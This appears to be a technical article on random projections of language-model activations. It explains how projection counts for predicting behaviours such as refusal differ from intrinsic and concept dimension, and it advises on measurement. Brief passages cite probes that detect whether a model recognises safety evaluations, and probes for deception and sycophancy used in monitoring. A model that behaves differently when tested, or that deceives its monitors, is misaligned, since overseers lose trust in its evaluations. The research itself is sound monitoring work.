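# How many random projections predict a behaviour, and how many dimensions encode the concept behind it

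## The question and the three numbers involved

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, to the next. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Every token has its own activation vector at every layer, usually with a few thousand coordinates. Many researchers search these vectors for information about what the model will do next, and they often summarize what they find as the number of dimensions for a concept such as refusal or truth.

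Suppose the activation vectors at some layer of a model have 4,096 coordinates, and a researcher wants to predict whether the model will refuse a question. She draws ten directions at random, projects each activation vector onto them, and trains a simple classifier on the ten resulting numbers. The classifier predicts refusals well. This shows that ten random projections are enough to predict the behaviour, but not that the network encodes the concept behind it in about ten dimensions. She might conclude that it does because ten numbers seem unable to carry more than ten dimensions of information. Both quantities are also easily confused with a third, the dimension of the set of activation vectors itself.

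### Activations, probes and random projections

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made a forecast of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 28 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 coordinates. The model answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, refused 147, and gave wrong answers, or confabulations, to the other 402. For each question, Kazei saved the activation vector of the prompt's last token at every layer, before the model began its answer. Each layer has 784 of these vectors, which are points in a space with 2,048 axes. These points form the layer's activation cloud on that dataset, and 2,048 is the cloud's ambient dimension, d.

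A linear probe is a predictor that multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks weights that make the sum high for one label (here, "refused") and low for the other ("confabulated"). The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the activation space, and the sum measures how far a point lies along that direction. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, likewise describe linear readouts of brain activity as projections along a direction.

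A random projection is the same kind of weighted sum, or dot product, except that the weights come from a random number generator, usually one that draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Neither the labels nor the cloud has any influence on them. Principal components differ in this respect, because an analyst computes them from the cloud: the first is the direction along which the points spread out most, the next is the direction of most remaining spread, and so on. (Kazei's probe worked on the first 16 principal components rather than on all 2,048 coordinates.)

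Projecting points onto a moderately large set of random directions roughly preserves the distances between them, a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) treats random projections as a neutral baseline for this reason, but warns that they may lose important directions when the points are spread much further in some directions than in others. In practice, random projections mostly save space. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps, and *LOCKR* (2026) describes a detector for wrong answers that such a model has settled on too early. The detector works from 128 random projections of each activation vector, so that a record of many steps and layers fits in storage and models of different widths share one format.

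### Measuring how good a forecast is

Two measures of performance recur in this literature. Both mean little unless the predictor faces data that played no part in its training.

When the label is a quantity, the usual measure is R squared. Take the predictor's squared errors, divide their sum by the sum one would get from always guessing the label's average, and subtract the result from one:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

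Here y is the true label, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average label. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. One that does worse scores below 0, which can happen on new data.

R squared is the share of the label's variation that the predictor captures, which is easy to confuse with the share of the cloud's variation that the label accounts for. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the two can differ widely. They passed pairs of numbers (the labels) through a fixed random map and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the pair from the network's features (the cloud) with an R squared close to 1. In the opposite direction, a linear prediction from the pair captured only about a fifth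 of the features' variance in wide networks.

The usual measure for a yes-or-no label is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here it is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen confabulation. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Kazei's probe reached 0.944. Plain accuracy would be harder to interpret here, because a predictor that always answered "confabulated" would be right on 73.2% of these questions even though its AUC would be 0.5.

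A single random projection can be nearly useless by this measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether activations distinguish safety-test prompts from ordinary user conversations. Trained probes reached an AUC of 0.7 or more, whereas random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer of six models. That average must be near 0.5 however the activations are distributed, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, and a random draw is equally likely to give either. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, because it shows that individual random directions did badly too.

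### The concept and the behaviour

In the opening example, the classifier predicts a behaviour, refusal, but the conclusion is about a concept, meaning whatever the network represents behind the refusal. The behaviour can occur without the concept, and vice versa.

The two counts can differ when a behaviour depends on a single combination of a concept's several dimensions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models assign responsibility and blame. It uses five of the factors to which psychologists trace such judgments: whether the person intended the act, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to. The model answers with one of four words, from "no" to "high". If that answer depended only on some weighted sum of the five factors, a predictor that found the sum could forecast every answer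 without revealing anything about the individual factors. The predictor would need only one dimension, although the judgment involved five factors. Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each factor, which is a more direct way to study the concept. Those probes generally did worse when they had only 64 random projections of each activation vector. Yu and colleagues note that even a successful probe shows only that a classifier can access the information, not whether the model uses it as a human reasoner would.

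A behaviour may also be predictable from things other than the concept. All 147 refusals in Kazei's data came on questions about events after the end of the model's training data, and nearly every such question names a year. The best classifier using only features of the question scored 7.4 percentage points below the probe, so much of the forecast was available without looking inside the model. It is also unclear whether the remainder reflects a concept of not knowing. The refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into the model's vocabulary, the ten top-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Kazei then pushed the activations for 30 confabulated answers along this direction. With the largest push, every answer opened with refusal wording, but only 30% ended up as refusals. Kazei interprets the direction as a late commitment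 to an opening phrase rather than a general representation of self-knowledge, and the experiment supports that reading. A dimension that predicts these refusals would therefore not encode whether the model knows the answer.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes a familiar problem in work on monitoring. A probe for deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) may fail on a new dataset because it learned correlations specific to the old one.

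### Projection count, intrinsic dimension and concept dimension

The projection count, k, is the smallest number of random projections from which a specified predictor, trained on specified data, reaches a specified level of performance. Even if the network stays the same, k may change when a more flexible predictor replaces the linear probe, when the number of training examples doubles, or when the required AUC rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The 128 projections in *LOCKR* and the 64 in the study of blame were settings fixed in advance, so they are not projection counts in this sense. Finding k requires testing a range of projection numbers. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports such a test, in which random projections of an image model's features were used to predict brain responses. The predictions improved quickly at first and then levelled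 off, and it took about 30,000 to 50,000 projections to match the full set of features. A slightly lower target would have given a smaller k.

The intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of coordinates needed locally to say where a point lies within the activation cloud, however the cloud curves. It is a property of the set of points and doesn't depend on any label or predictor. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares it to a sheet of paper folded into a crane, which takes up three dimensions although the paper's surface is still two-dimensional. Perich also gives an example from neuroscience. Recordings from more than a hundred grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position, mostly stayed within about six linear dimensions, and within those six they lay on a doughnut-shaped surface where two coordinates specify a point. The activity therefore has more than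 a hundred dimensions when counted by neurons, about six when counted by linear dimensions, and an intrinsic dimension of two.

The middle figure in that example is close to the linear span, which is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the points. Real data are noisy, and a little noise in every direction raises the span to its maximum. Researchers therefore tend to report an effective rank, which summarises how many linear directions carry most of the variance. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, a common version is the number of principal components that account for 80% of the variance.

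The concept dimension is the number of dimensions that encode a concept. It depends on both the cloud and the label, so it can change when only the label changes. It has no agreed definition. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five quantities that people call "dimension" in this setting and that can differ, so a claim about concept dimension is incomplete without the definition used.

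### A circle in three-dimensional space

Points spread evenly around a flat circle in three-dimensional space, as in a drawing in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025), show how these numbers differ. The ambient dimension is 3. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single angle specifies any point on the circle. The linear span is 2, because the circle fits in a plane but not in a line. If the circle is bent out of its plane, the span rises to 3 while the intrinsic dimension remains 1.

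If each point is labelled with its horizontal coordinate, x, the horizontal direction alone is enough to determine the label. One direction would not be enough if the label were the point's full position on the circle, because every value of x except the two extremes belongs to two points.

Unlike the ideal direction, a random projection mixes x with the other coordinate in the plane, y. With the third coordinate set to zero for every point, a projection with weights a, b and c returns ax + by. The best linear prediction of x from this value has an R squared of a²/(a² + b²), which averages one half over random draws. A second random projection gives a second equation in x and y, and solving the two equations gives x exactly. The projection count is therefore 2 if the required R squared is 1, but if 0.5 is enough, one projection suffices in half of all draws. These results would be the same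 if the flat circle were placed in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the additional weights would all multiply zeros.

Language models contain something like this circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day of the week over a set of template sentences, and the seven averages formed a ring in calendar order. A label such as "weekend" would need only one direction there, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can separate them from the other five days. But when Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the ring, the model's behaviour changed in steps, and in natural text the activations gathered in seven clusters with little between them. The intrinsic dimension of 1 therefore describes the curve drawn through the averages better than it describes the activations.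 *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same model uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out which month is six months after August, so we can't always infer how a model calculates from the shape of its activations.

### From a count to a dimension

Published papers differ in whether they infer a dimension from a count. *State of Mind* (2026) presents a model of brain recordings whose internal state has 2,048 coordinates, and tests a linear probe on only the top principal components of that state. The probe reached half of its full score with 12 components, 80% with 48, and 90% with 96 on one task and 128 on another. The paper concludes that the information the probe reads is concentrated in about a hundred directions. That figure depends on the 90% threshold and on the use of principal components. On one task, 32 random dimensions scored 1.5%, compared with 4.0% for the top 32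 components. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) compresses activation vectors to 64 random projections before measuring their geometry, but states that this does not make the vectors intrinsically 64-dimensional.

Suppose a predictor reaches a stated level of performance from k random projections. Can we infer anything from k about the intrinsic dimension of the activation cloud, or about the number of dimensions that encode the concept? That depends on what determines each of the three numbers, and on when measuring one puts a limit on another.

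## Predicting how many random projections will be enough

A linear predictor can forecast a label from a few random projections if the label depends on directions in which the activations vary a lot. The number of projections needed may depend little on how many directions encode the concept. In the three worked cases below, a single direction encodes the concept and only the distribution of activations changes, yet the number of projections needed ranges from 9 to about 3,690.

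### A formula for R squared

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of the activation coordinates, y = w·x, where x is the activation vector and w is a fixed weight vector. The concept is then a single direction, and a probe using every coordinate would reach an R squared of 1. Suppose also that the activations average to zero, which keeps the formulas short.

The covariance matrix S describes how the cloud spreads. For any vector v, the variance of v·x is v·Sv. This equals the squared length of S^(1/2)v, where S^(1/2) is the matrix square root of S. In principal component coordinates, S^(1/2) multiplies each coordinate of v by the cloud's standard deviation in that direction.

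Now draw k random vectors g₁, …, gₖ. The predictor receives only the k numbers g₁·x, …, gₖ·x, and a linear predictor adds them up with weights b₁, …, bₖ. Its error on one activation vector is

y − ŷ = (w − b₁g₁ − … − bₖgₖ)·x

and the variance of that error is

|S^(1/2)w − b₁S^(1/2)g₁ − … − bₖS^(1/2)gₖ|²

Training picks the weights b that make this variance as small as possible. In geometric terms, the k vectors S^(1/2)gᵢ span a flat subspace, and the best weights give the point of that subspace nearest to S^(1/2)w, which is its orthogonal projection. The variance of y is |S^(1/2)w|², so the definition of R squared and Pythagoras' theorem give

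R² = |Pu|², where u = S^(1/2)w / |S^(1/2)w|

Here u is a vector of length one, and P projects it onto the subspace that the vectors S^(1/2)gᵢ span. For the flat circle from the previous section, S^(1/2) turns a random vector (a, b, c) into a multiple of (a, b, 0) and u is (1, 0, 0), so the formula gives a²/(a² + b²), as before.

Few real labels are exact weighted sums of the activations. When a label is not, the formula applies to the part of it that a linear probe on all coordinates can predict. If that probe reaches an R squared of 0.8, k random projections reach an R squared of 0.8 × |Pu|².

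The formula also assumes unlimited training data. *On Principal Components Regression, Random Projections, and Column Subsampling* (Slawski, 2017) derives a version for n training examples. The prediction error in this version has two parts: the squared distance just described, which shrinks as k grows, and σ²k/n, which grows with k, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Adding projections can therefore make a forecast worse when examples are few and labels are noisy.

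### How k projections divide among the principal components

The random vectors are initially equally likely to point in any direction. Multiplying them by S^(1/2) tilts them towards the directions in which the cloud has high variance, so their span comes closer to some labels than to others.

Slawski's analysis makes this more precise. For each principal component j, let ηⱼ be the share of that component that k random projections capture on average. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to k if the cloud spans at least k dimensions. The expected R squared for a label is the average of these shares, weighted by how much of the label's variance comes from each component.

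In 2017 Slawski wrote that the relationship between a component's variance and its share was not well understood. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, supplied an approximate formula. If component j has variance λⱼ, then

ηⱼ ≈ γλⱼ / (1 + γλⱼ)

where γ is the number that makes the shares add up to k. Components with variance well above 1/γ get a share close to 1, and components well below it get almost nothing. Adding projections raises γ, so more components pass the threshold. Dereziński and colleagues prove that the approximation is good when k is smaller than the stable rank, which is the cloud's total variance divided by its largest variance in any direction, and when the stable rank is itself large.

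A researcher who knows the cloud's principal components can therefore estimate the projection count for any linear label without drawing a single random vector.

### Three clouds and a one-dimensional concept

In each case below, the activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates and the label is one direction. The projection count is how many projections are needed for the expected R squared to reach 90%.

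**Cloud A has the same variance in every direction**, so k random projections capture an expected k/4,096 of each component. This is also the expected R squared for any label. One hundred projections give an R squared of 2.4%, and reaching 90% takes about 3,690. The result varies little between random draws. According to a proposition in Bell (2026), *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, the squared length of such a projection follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. With 100 projections, that implies a standard deviation of about a third of a percentage point.

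**Cloud B lies in a 10-dimensional subspace, with equal variance in every direction inside it.** The other 4,086 directions have no variance, so the expected R squared with k projections is k/10, which gives 90% for nine projections and 100% for ten. This holds for any linear label that varies within the subspace, so the count of nine depends on the cloud's ten dimensions, not the concept's one. Individual draws differ more than in cloud A, and about two in three reach 90% with nine projections. Slawski shows that with ten projections the error is zero with probability one.

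**Cloud C has variance 4,095 along the concept direction and variance 1 along each of the other 4,095.** Half of the total variance thus lies along the concept. A random projection returns the concept's value times a random weight, plus a sum of 4,095 small contributions from the other directions. On average, the concept's part and the rest have equal variance. One projection gives an expected R squared of about 34%. Further projections repeat the concept's value with fresh noise, and averaging removes much of the noise, so ten projections give about 89% and eleven just over 90%. (The stable rank is only 2, so the guarantee from Dereziński and colleagues does not cover ten projections, but their formula still gives about 90%.)

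The last row of the table adds a different label in cloud C, one that depends on a single low-variance direction.

| Cloud and label | 1 projection | 10 projections | 100 projections | Count for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any direction | 0.02% | 0.24% | 2.4% | about 3,690 |
| B, any direction in the subspace | 10% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| C, the high-variance direction | 34% | 89% | 99% | 11 |
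| C, a low-variance direction | 0.02% | 0.22% | 2.4% | about 3,690 |

The two labels in cloud C have the same concept dimension and come from the same activations, so neither the concept dimension nor any property of the cloud alone can explain why one label needs more than 300 times as many projections as the other. The count also depends on the required score. For the high-variance label, raising the target from 90% to 99% raises the count from 11 to about 100, and reaching an R squared of exactly 1 takes all 4,096 projections, although a single principal component would be enough.

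### Whitening

Whitening multiplies every activation vector by the inverse of S^(1/2), which gives every direction the same variance. In cloud C this divides the concept coordinate by about 64 and leaves the others unchanged, which produces cloud A. The projection count for the concept rises from 11 to about 3,690.

Whitening is invertible, so the whitened activations contain the same information, and the concept is still one direction. A linear probe trained on all the coordinates would do equally well before and after whitening, as long as nothing in its training penalizes large weights. If the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, we can fold the inverse of the whitening into that matrix, and the network then produces the same output for every input. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have projection counts of 11 and 3,690 for the same one-dimensional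 concept.

If we stretch the concept direction of cloud A far enough, one projection is enough to reach 90%, and if we shrink it far enough, the count approaches 4,096. We therefore can't infer how many directions encode a concept from the projection count alone, because an invertible linear map can change the count but leaves the number of directions the same. Preprocessing can also change the count by accident. Many analysts first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which for cloud C is the same as whitening when the concept lies along a coordinate axis.

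Cloud A is a poor model of real activations. Bell studied ten open-weight language models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters and found that the differences between their activation vectors for different prompts were far from evenly spread. Slawski's paper gives a rule of thumb, based on earlier work by Halko and colleagues, that is useful when a few components hold most of the variance. On average, 2r + 1 Gaussian random projections leave at most twice as much of the cloud's variance unexplained as the top r principal components do. In one of Slawski's simulations, with 1,000 examples and 500 coordinates, prediction error was lowest with 40 principal components or 80 random projections. *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles* (2021) extends the benefit of rapidly falling variances to a wider class of loss functions, and to new data as well as the training inputs.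 However, the rule of thumb limits the unexplained variance of the cloud as a whole, so predictions of a label that depends on a low-variance direction may still be poor.

### Preserving distances

The R squared formula covers a linear predictor and one label at a time. Several well-known theorems are more general, and people often cite them to explain why random projections work so well. Most of them give a sufficient number of projections, which may be far more than needed.

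The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns the distances between n points. In the form that Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) use in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, a suitable linear map to k dimensions exists whenever

k > 8 ln(n) / ε²

and it changes every squared distance between the points by a factor of at most 1 ± ε. Random projections with a suitable rescaling achieve this with high probability. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, explains why. Take the vector that joins two of the points. The square of one random projection of it is a noisy estimate of its squared length, and averaging k independent estimates reduces the noise. The chance that the average is off by more than a fraction ε falls exponentially with kε². There are about n²/2 pairs of points, so k has to grow only with the logarithm of n to keep the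 chance of any failure small.

The lemma's bound depends on the number of points and the tolerated distortion, not on the labels, the points' intrinsic dimension or the number of coordinates. (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that the number of coordinates matters, but the standard statement of the lemma doesn't include it.) For Kazei's 784 activation vectors, the bound is 214 projections at a tolerance of 50% and more than 5,300 at 10%, although the vectors have only 2,048 coordinates. The lemma therefore doesn't explain why a researcher can get good forecasts of refusal from ten projections. Her predictor succeeds because it only needs to separate refusals from other answers, which is possible even when most distances are badly distorted.

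A finite list of points also leaves out the activations that the model has yet to produce. Baraniuk and Wakin (2006), in *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds*, deal with this by assuming that all activations lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, of intrinsic dimension m. They place a fine grid of points on the manifold and on the flat planes that touch it at those points. They then apply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to the grid and use a limit on the manifold's curvature to extend the result to every point in between. The number of projections that suffices is

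k = O( m · log(dVR/(τε)) · log(1/ρ) / ε² )

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". V is the manifold's volume, R describes how efficiently small patches cover it, and ρ is the probability of failure. The length τ is small if the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

This bound contains the intrinsic dimension m as a multiplying factor, but it can't be used to estimate m from an observed count. A count can be large because m is large, because the manifold is long and tightly curved, or because the tolerance is strict. The constant is also very large. For a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 50% and a failure probability of 5%, the constants that Baraniuk and Wakin derive give more than 100,000 projections, although two are enough to determine every point on the circle. *Random projections of random manifolds* (2016) studies typical randomly generated manifolds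 instead of the worst case, and derives approximate bounds more than a hundred times smaller.

*Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of Rn* (Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli, 2021) proves a lower bound on the number of output dimensions that any map, random or not, needs to keep all distances on a manifold nearly unchanged. The bound depends on the manifold's dimension, volume and diameter and on how sharply it bends. Predicting one label doesn't require preserving the whole geometry, so it can succeed with fewer projections.

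### The margin of a yes-or-no label

For yes-or-no labels, the number of random projections needed depends on how clearly the two classes separate. Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, study "robust" concepts, which are closely related to labels with a large margin. Blum defines the margin using a vector w that separates the classes, so that w·x is positive for one and negative for the other. The labels have margin γ if the cosine of the angle between w and x is at least γ in absolute value for every example x. A large margin means that every example is far from the boundary relative to its own length.

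Small changes in angle can't move an example across the boundary if the margin is large. Random projection changes angles only slightly when k is big enough, so the classes remain separable. In the version that Blum gives,

k = O( (1/γ²) · log(1/(εδ)) )

random projections are enough for a linear classifier to make errors on at most a fraction ε of examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw. The number of coordinates again plays no role.

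Clouds A and C show how this relates to the R squared formula. Take an example that lies one standard deviation from the boundary. In cloud A its coordinate along w is 1 and its length is about 64, so the cosine is 1/64 and 1/γ² is about 4,096. In cloud C the coordinate is about 64 and the length about 90, so the cosine is about 0.7 and 1/γ² is 2. (Neither cloud has a strict margin, because some examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, but the comparison holds for typical ones.)

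Blum describes a problem with margin γ as "really only" an O(1/γ²)-dimensional problem. This is a reasonable way to say that the problem is no harder to learn than one with that many coordinates, but it would be wrong as a claim about how the network encodes the concept, because the classes differ along the single direction w whatever the margin is. Kabán and Durrant's *Structure from Randomness in Halfspace Learning with the Zero-One Loss* later derived error bounds for classifiers trained on random projections that are tighter under other kinds of favourable geometry.

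Blum also shows that a single random direction classifies with an error of at most 1/2 − γ/4, with probability roughly proportional to the margin γ. At a margin of 1/64, that bound is 49.6%, barely below the 50% error expected from random guessing.

### Nonlinear predictors and the embedding theorem

A nonlinear predictor sometimes needs far fewer projections than a linear one. The embedding theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, which builds on earlier work by Whitney, applies when the activations lie on a compact set of intrinsic dimension m. It shows that almost any choice of more than 2m linear projections gives different readings for any two different points. The readings therefore determine the point and any label that depends only on the activations.

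The factor of two comes from counting pairs. Two points give the same readings only if their difference projects to zero on every random vector. Specifying a pair of points takes 2m coordinates, and each projection adds one equation that the pair must satisfy. When there are more equations than coordinates, generally no two distinct points satisfy them all.

Intrinsic dimension can therefore limit the count for an ideal nonlinear predictor while having no bearing on the count for a linear one. Consider the closed curve that an angle θ traces through 4,096 dimensions with the coordinates

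cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 2048θ, sin 2048θ

The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. If θ is spread evenly around the circle, the 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so linear prediction works the same way on the curve as on cloud A. A linear predictor needs about 3,690 random projections to predict cos θ with an R squared of 90%. But according to the embedding theorem, three projections are enough to determine θ exactly.

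No practical predictor could use this. The curve is about 1,180 times as long as a circle of the same radius, and three projections squeeze it into a small region of three-dimensional space. Points with very different values of θ become so close that the slightest noise would make them impossible to tell apart. Baraniuk and Wakin point out that Whitney's theorem does not guarantee stability. Their bound requires many more projections because it guarantees that distant points stay apart.

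### Rebuilding the activations from random projections

When the activations fill a flat subspace, a predictor can recover them exactly without an elaborate nonlinear function. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers designed so that people can follow their decisions. These models first convert a network's activations into scores for named concepts, such as "yellow belly" for a bird, and then choose a class from the scores alone. The proof explains why a model may stay accurate when random directions replace the concept directions.

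They make three assumptions:

- The activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Each activation vector is then a = Uz, where z holds m coordinates and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.
- The network's original classifier multiplies a by a weight matrix W and turns the results into probabilities.
- The scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of K random Gaussian rows, K is at least m, and σ is an invertible function such as tanh.

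The new classifier receives only the scores c. It first applies the inverse of σ to get Pa, which equals PUz. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and because P is Gaussian, the columns are linearly independent with probability one. The K equations therefore have a single solution for the m unknowns in z, which the classifier finds by multiplying Pa by the pseudoinverse of PU. It then multiplies z by U to recover the activation vector a and applies W as the original classifier did, so it makes the same prediction on every input.

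The proof doesn't mention any particular concept. Once the predictor has rebuilt the activations, it can compute every label that they determine, whether one direction encodes it or all m do. For a flat cloud without noise, m is thus an upper limit on the projection count of every label at once. Cloud B is an example of this, and it shows that the limit may tell us only about the cloud. (The experiments that accompany the proof belong to the next section.)

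Real activations do not lie exactly in a small subspace, and small departures from it can greatly increase the number of projections needed. Suppose we add noise to cloud B, with a variance of 0.001 in each of the 4,086 empty directions, compared with 1 in each of the original ten. The noise is negligible in any one direction, but a random projection picks it up from all of them, and together it makes up 29% of the total variance. By the formula of Dereziński and colleagues, ten projections now give an R squared of about 53% instead of 100%, and the number needed for 90% rises from 9 to about 45, though this last figure is beyond the range their guarantee covers. Using that number as an estimate of the subspace's dimension would overstate it by a factor of more than four. Principal components would still show ten large variances and 4,086 tiny ones.

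For a curved manifold, Schmalwasser and colleagues argue more loosely that if the projections preserve its geometry, a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn to undo them. The argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples will find it. Baraniuk and Wakin likewise say it's difficult to give a general-purpose method for recovering points on a manifold from their projections.

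### One projection is enough for an unrestricted predictor

If we place no restriction on the predictor and test it only on its training data, one random projection is always enough, because the predictor can memorise the behaviour that goes with each projected value. Two distinct activation vectors have the same projection onto a random Gaussian vector g only if g is perpendicular to their difference. The vectors perpendicular to that difference form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the full space, and g falls in it with probability zero. The same is true across all pairs in any finite set, so the probability that any of the 306,936 pairs formed by Kazei's 784 activation vectors shares a projection is also zero.

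Each training example therefore has its own number, so a lookup table from numbers to labels gets every training example right. The table works equally well for refusal, for whether the question's length is odd or even, or for labels assigned by coin flips. It would not help with a new question, because the new projection falls between two numbers in the table that may belong to unrelated examples.

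By the same argument, ten numbers can carry more than ten dimensions of information. With unlimited precision, one number can identify any of finitely many points, however many dimensions they span. Bell cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give a language model different activation vectors. One exact random projection would then be enough to identify any prompt in a finite collection, and therefore everything the model computes from it. In practice, a forecast from a few projections is limited by noise, the number of training examples and the kinds of function the predictor can learn.

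The number of projections needed therefore depends on the class of predictor. For the same activations and label on the trigonometric curve above, a linear predictor needs about 3,690 projections at 90%, an ideal nonlinear predictor needs at most three, and a lookup table needs one on any finite training set.

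## Measuring the projection count and checking what it belongs to

Two careful researchers can get very different projection counts for the same behaviour in the same network, because almost every step involves a choice that affects the count. The researcher predicting refusals should therefore make these choices before she looks at any scores. She starts with a set of questions, a record of which ones the model refused, and the activation vectors from one layer at one token position.

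### Splitting the data and scaling the activations

She divides the questions into three pools: one for fitting probes, one for tuning their settings and one for the final test. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) splits 6,000 tasks this way, into 4,000, 1,000 and 1,000, to predict which tasks a language model prefers. If she wants the layer that predicts best, she should choose it on the tuning pool too, because if she picked the best of 30 layers on the test pool, its score would be partly due to luck.

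Related questions belong in the same pool. If paraphrases of one question end up in both the fitting and the test pool, the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Gilg and colleagues ran a strict version of this test by training on 13 of 14 topics and predicting preferences on the remaining one. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlation between predicted and measured preferences was 0.943 on new tasks from familiar topics and 0.872 on new topics. If the target were a correlation of 0.9, some number of projections could reach it on familiar topics, but none would on new topics, because these probes already used every coordinate of the activations and still fell short.

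Next she centres the activations by subtracting the fitting pool's average from every vector. This makes no difference to a linear probe with an intercept, because the intercept absorbs any constant shift, but principal components and whitening require it.

Scaling has a much larger effect. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the count from 11 to about 3,690 in cloud C, but it can also lower a count if the concept lies in coordinates that vary little. Raw activations are a reasonable default because the count reflects the cloud as the network produces it. But if a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, they dominate every random projection and the count mostly reflects them, so the count is worth measuring both with and without scaling.

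### Drawing the projections

To make k projections, a researcher fills a matrix of k rows and d columns with random Gaussian numbers and multiplies every activation vector by it. Schmalwasser and colleagues also scale each row to length one. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, make the rows perpendicular as well.

Neither adjustment affects a linear probe that can use weights of any size, because the rows still span the same subspace. They do affect a ridge probe, which is a linear probe trained with a penalty on the squared size of its weights. With perpendicular rows of length one, setting k equal to d also tests the code. The rows then only rotate the activations, so a ridge probe with the same penalty must score exactly what it scores on the full activations.

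Some researchers instead pick k neurons at random, which is a random projection whose weight vectors each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ResNet50, an image classifier with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. With a random 20% of those neurons, a linear probe came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Over five random draws, Gaussian projections did clearly worse than the same number of randomly chosen neurons, as they also did on a version of the network trained on deliberately misleading images.

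If the concept in cloud C lies along a single neuron, Gaussian projections would predict it far better than random neurons. Ten Gaussian projections would give an R squared of about 89%, whereas ten random neurons would include the right one only once in about 410 tries. Random neurons can therefore work well only if many neurons carry the information. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) found that in image classifiers with a wide last hidden layer, the neurons in that layer tend to form groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. A large enough random subset therefore includes members of every group.

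This redundancy explains why random neurons work well enough, but not why they beat Gaussian projections, which also benefit when many neurons carry the same signal. One possible reason is that the neurons that vary most dominate a Gaussian projection, whereas one that varies little keeps its signal intact if it is drawn. Standardising the neurons before comparing the two methods would test this. Another possible reason is that the training schedule, which was the same for every probe, suited probes on neurons better. In either case, a count of random neurons is not interchangeable with a count of Gaussian projections.

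### Fitting the probe

She then fits a ridge probe, or its equivalent for yes-or-no labels, to the k projected values. The best penalty depends on k, so she must retune it for each k. A penalty that suits ten projections may be far too weak for a thousand, and the curve will then flatten or fall for reasons unrelated to the activations.

The number of labelled examples can also affect the projection count. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, image models' accuracy at predicting brain responses grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images. If the target is a share of the full activations' score, extra data therefore changes both the target and the curve, and the count may go up or down. Repeating the measurement with half the labels shows how sensitive the count is to the number of labels.

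The projection count needs to be measured separately for nonlinear probes. A small neural network trained on the same projections would show whether the linear count overstates how many projections a predictor needs, though the gap between linear and nonlinear predictors is unlikely to be as large in real networks as it was for the trigonometric curve.

### Sweeping k and reading off the count

She repeats this for a range of k, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to d, with extra values near the target. At each k she draws at least 20 random matrices and fits a new probe to each. If she draws one large matrix per repetition and uses its first k rows for each k, the points on each curve share their randomness, which makes the curve smoother.

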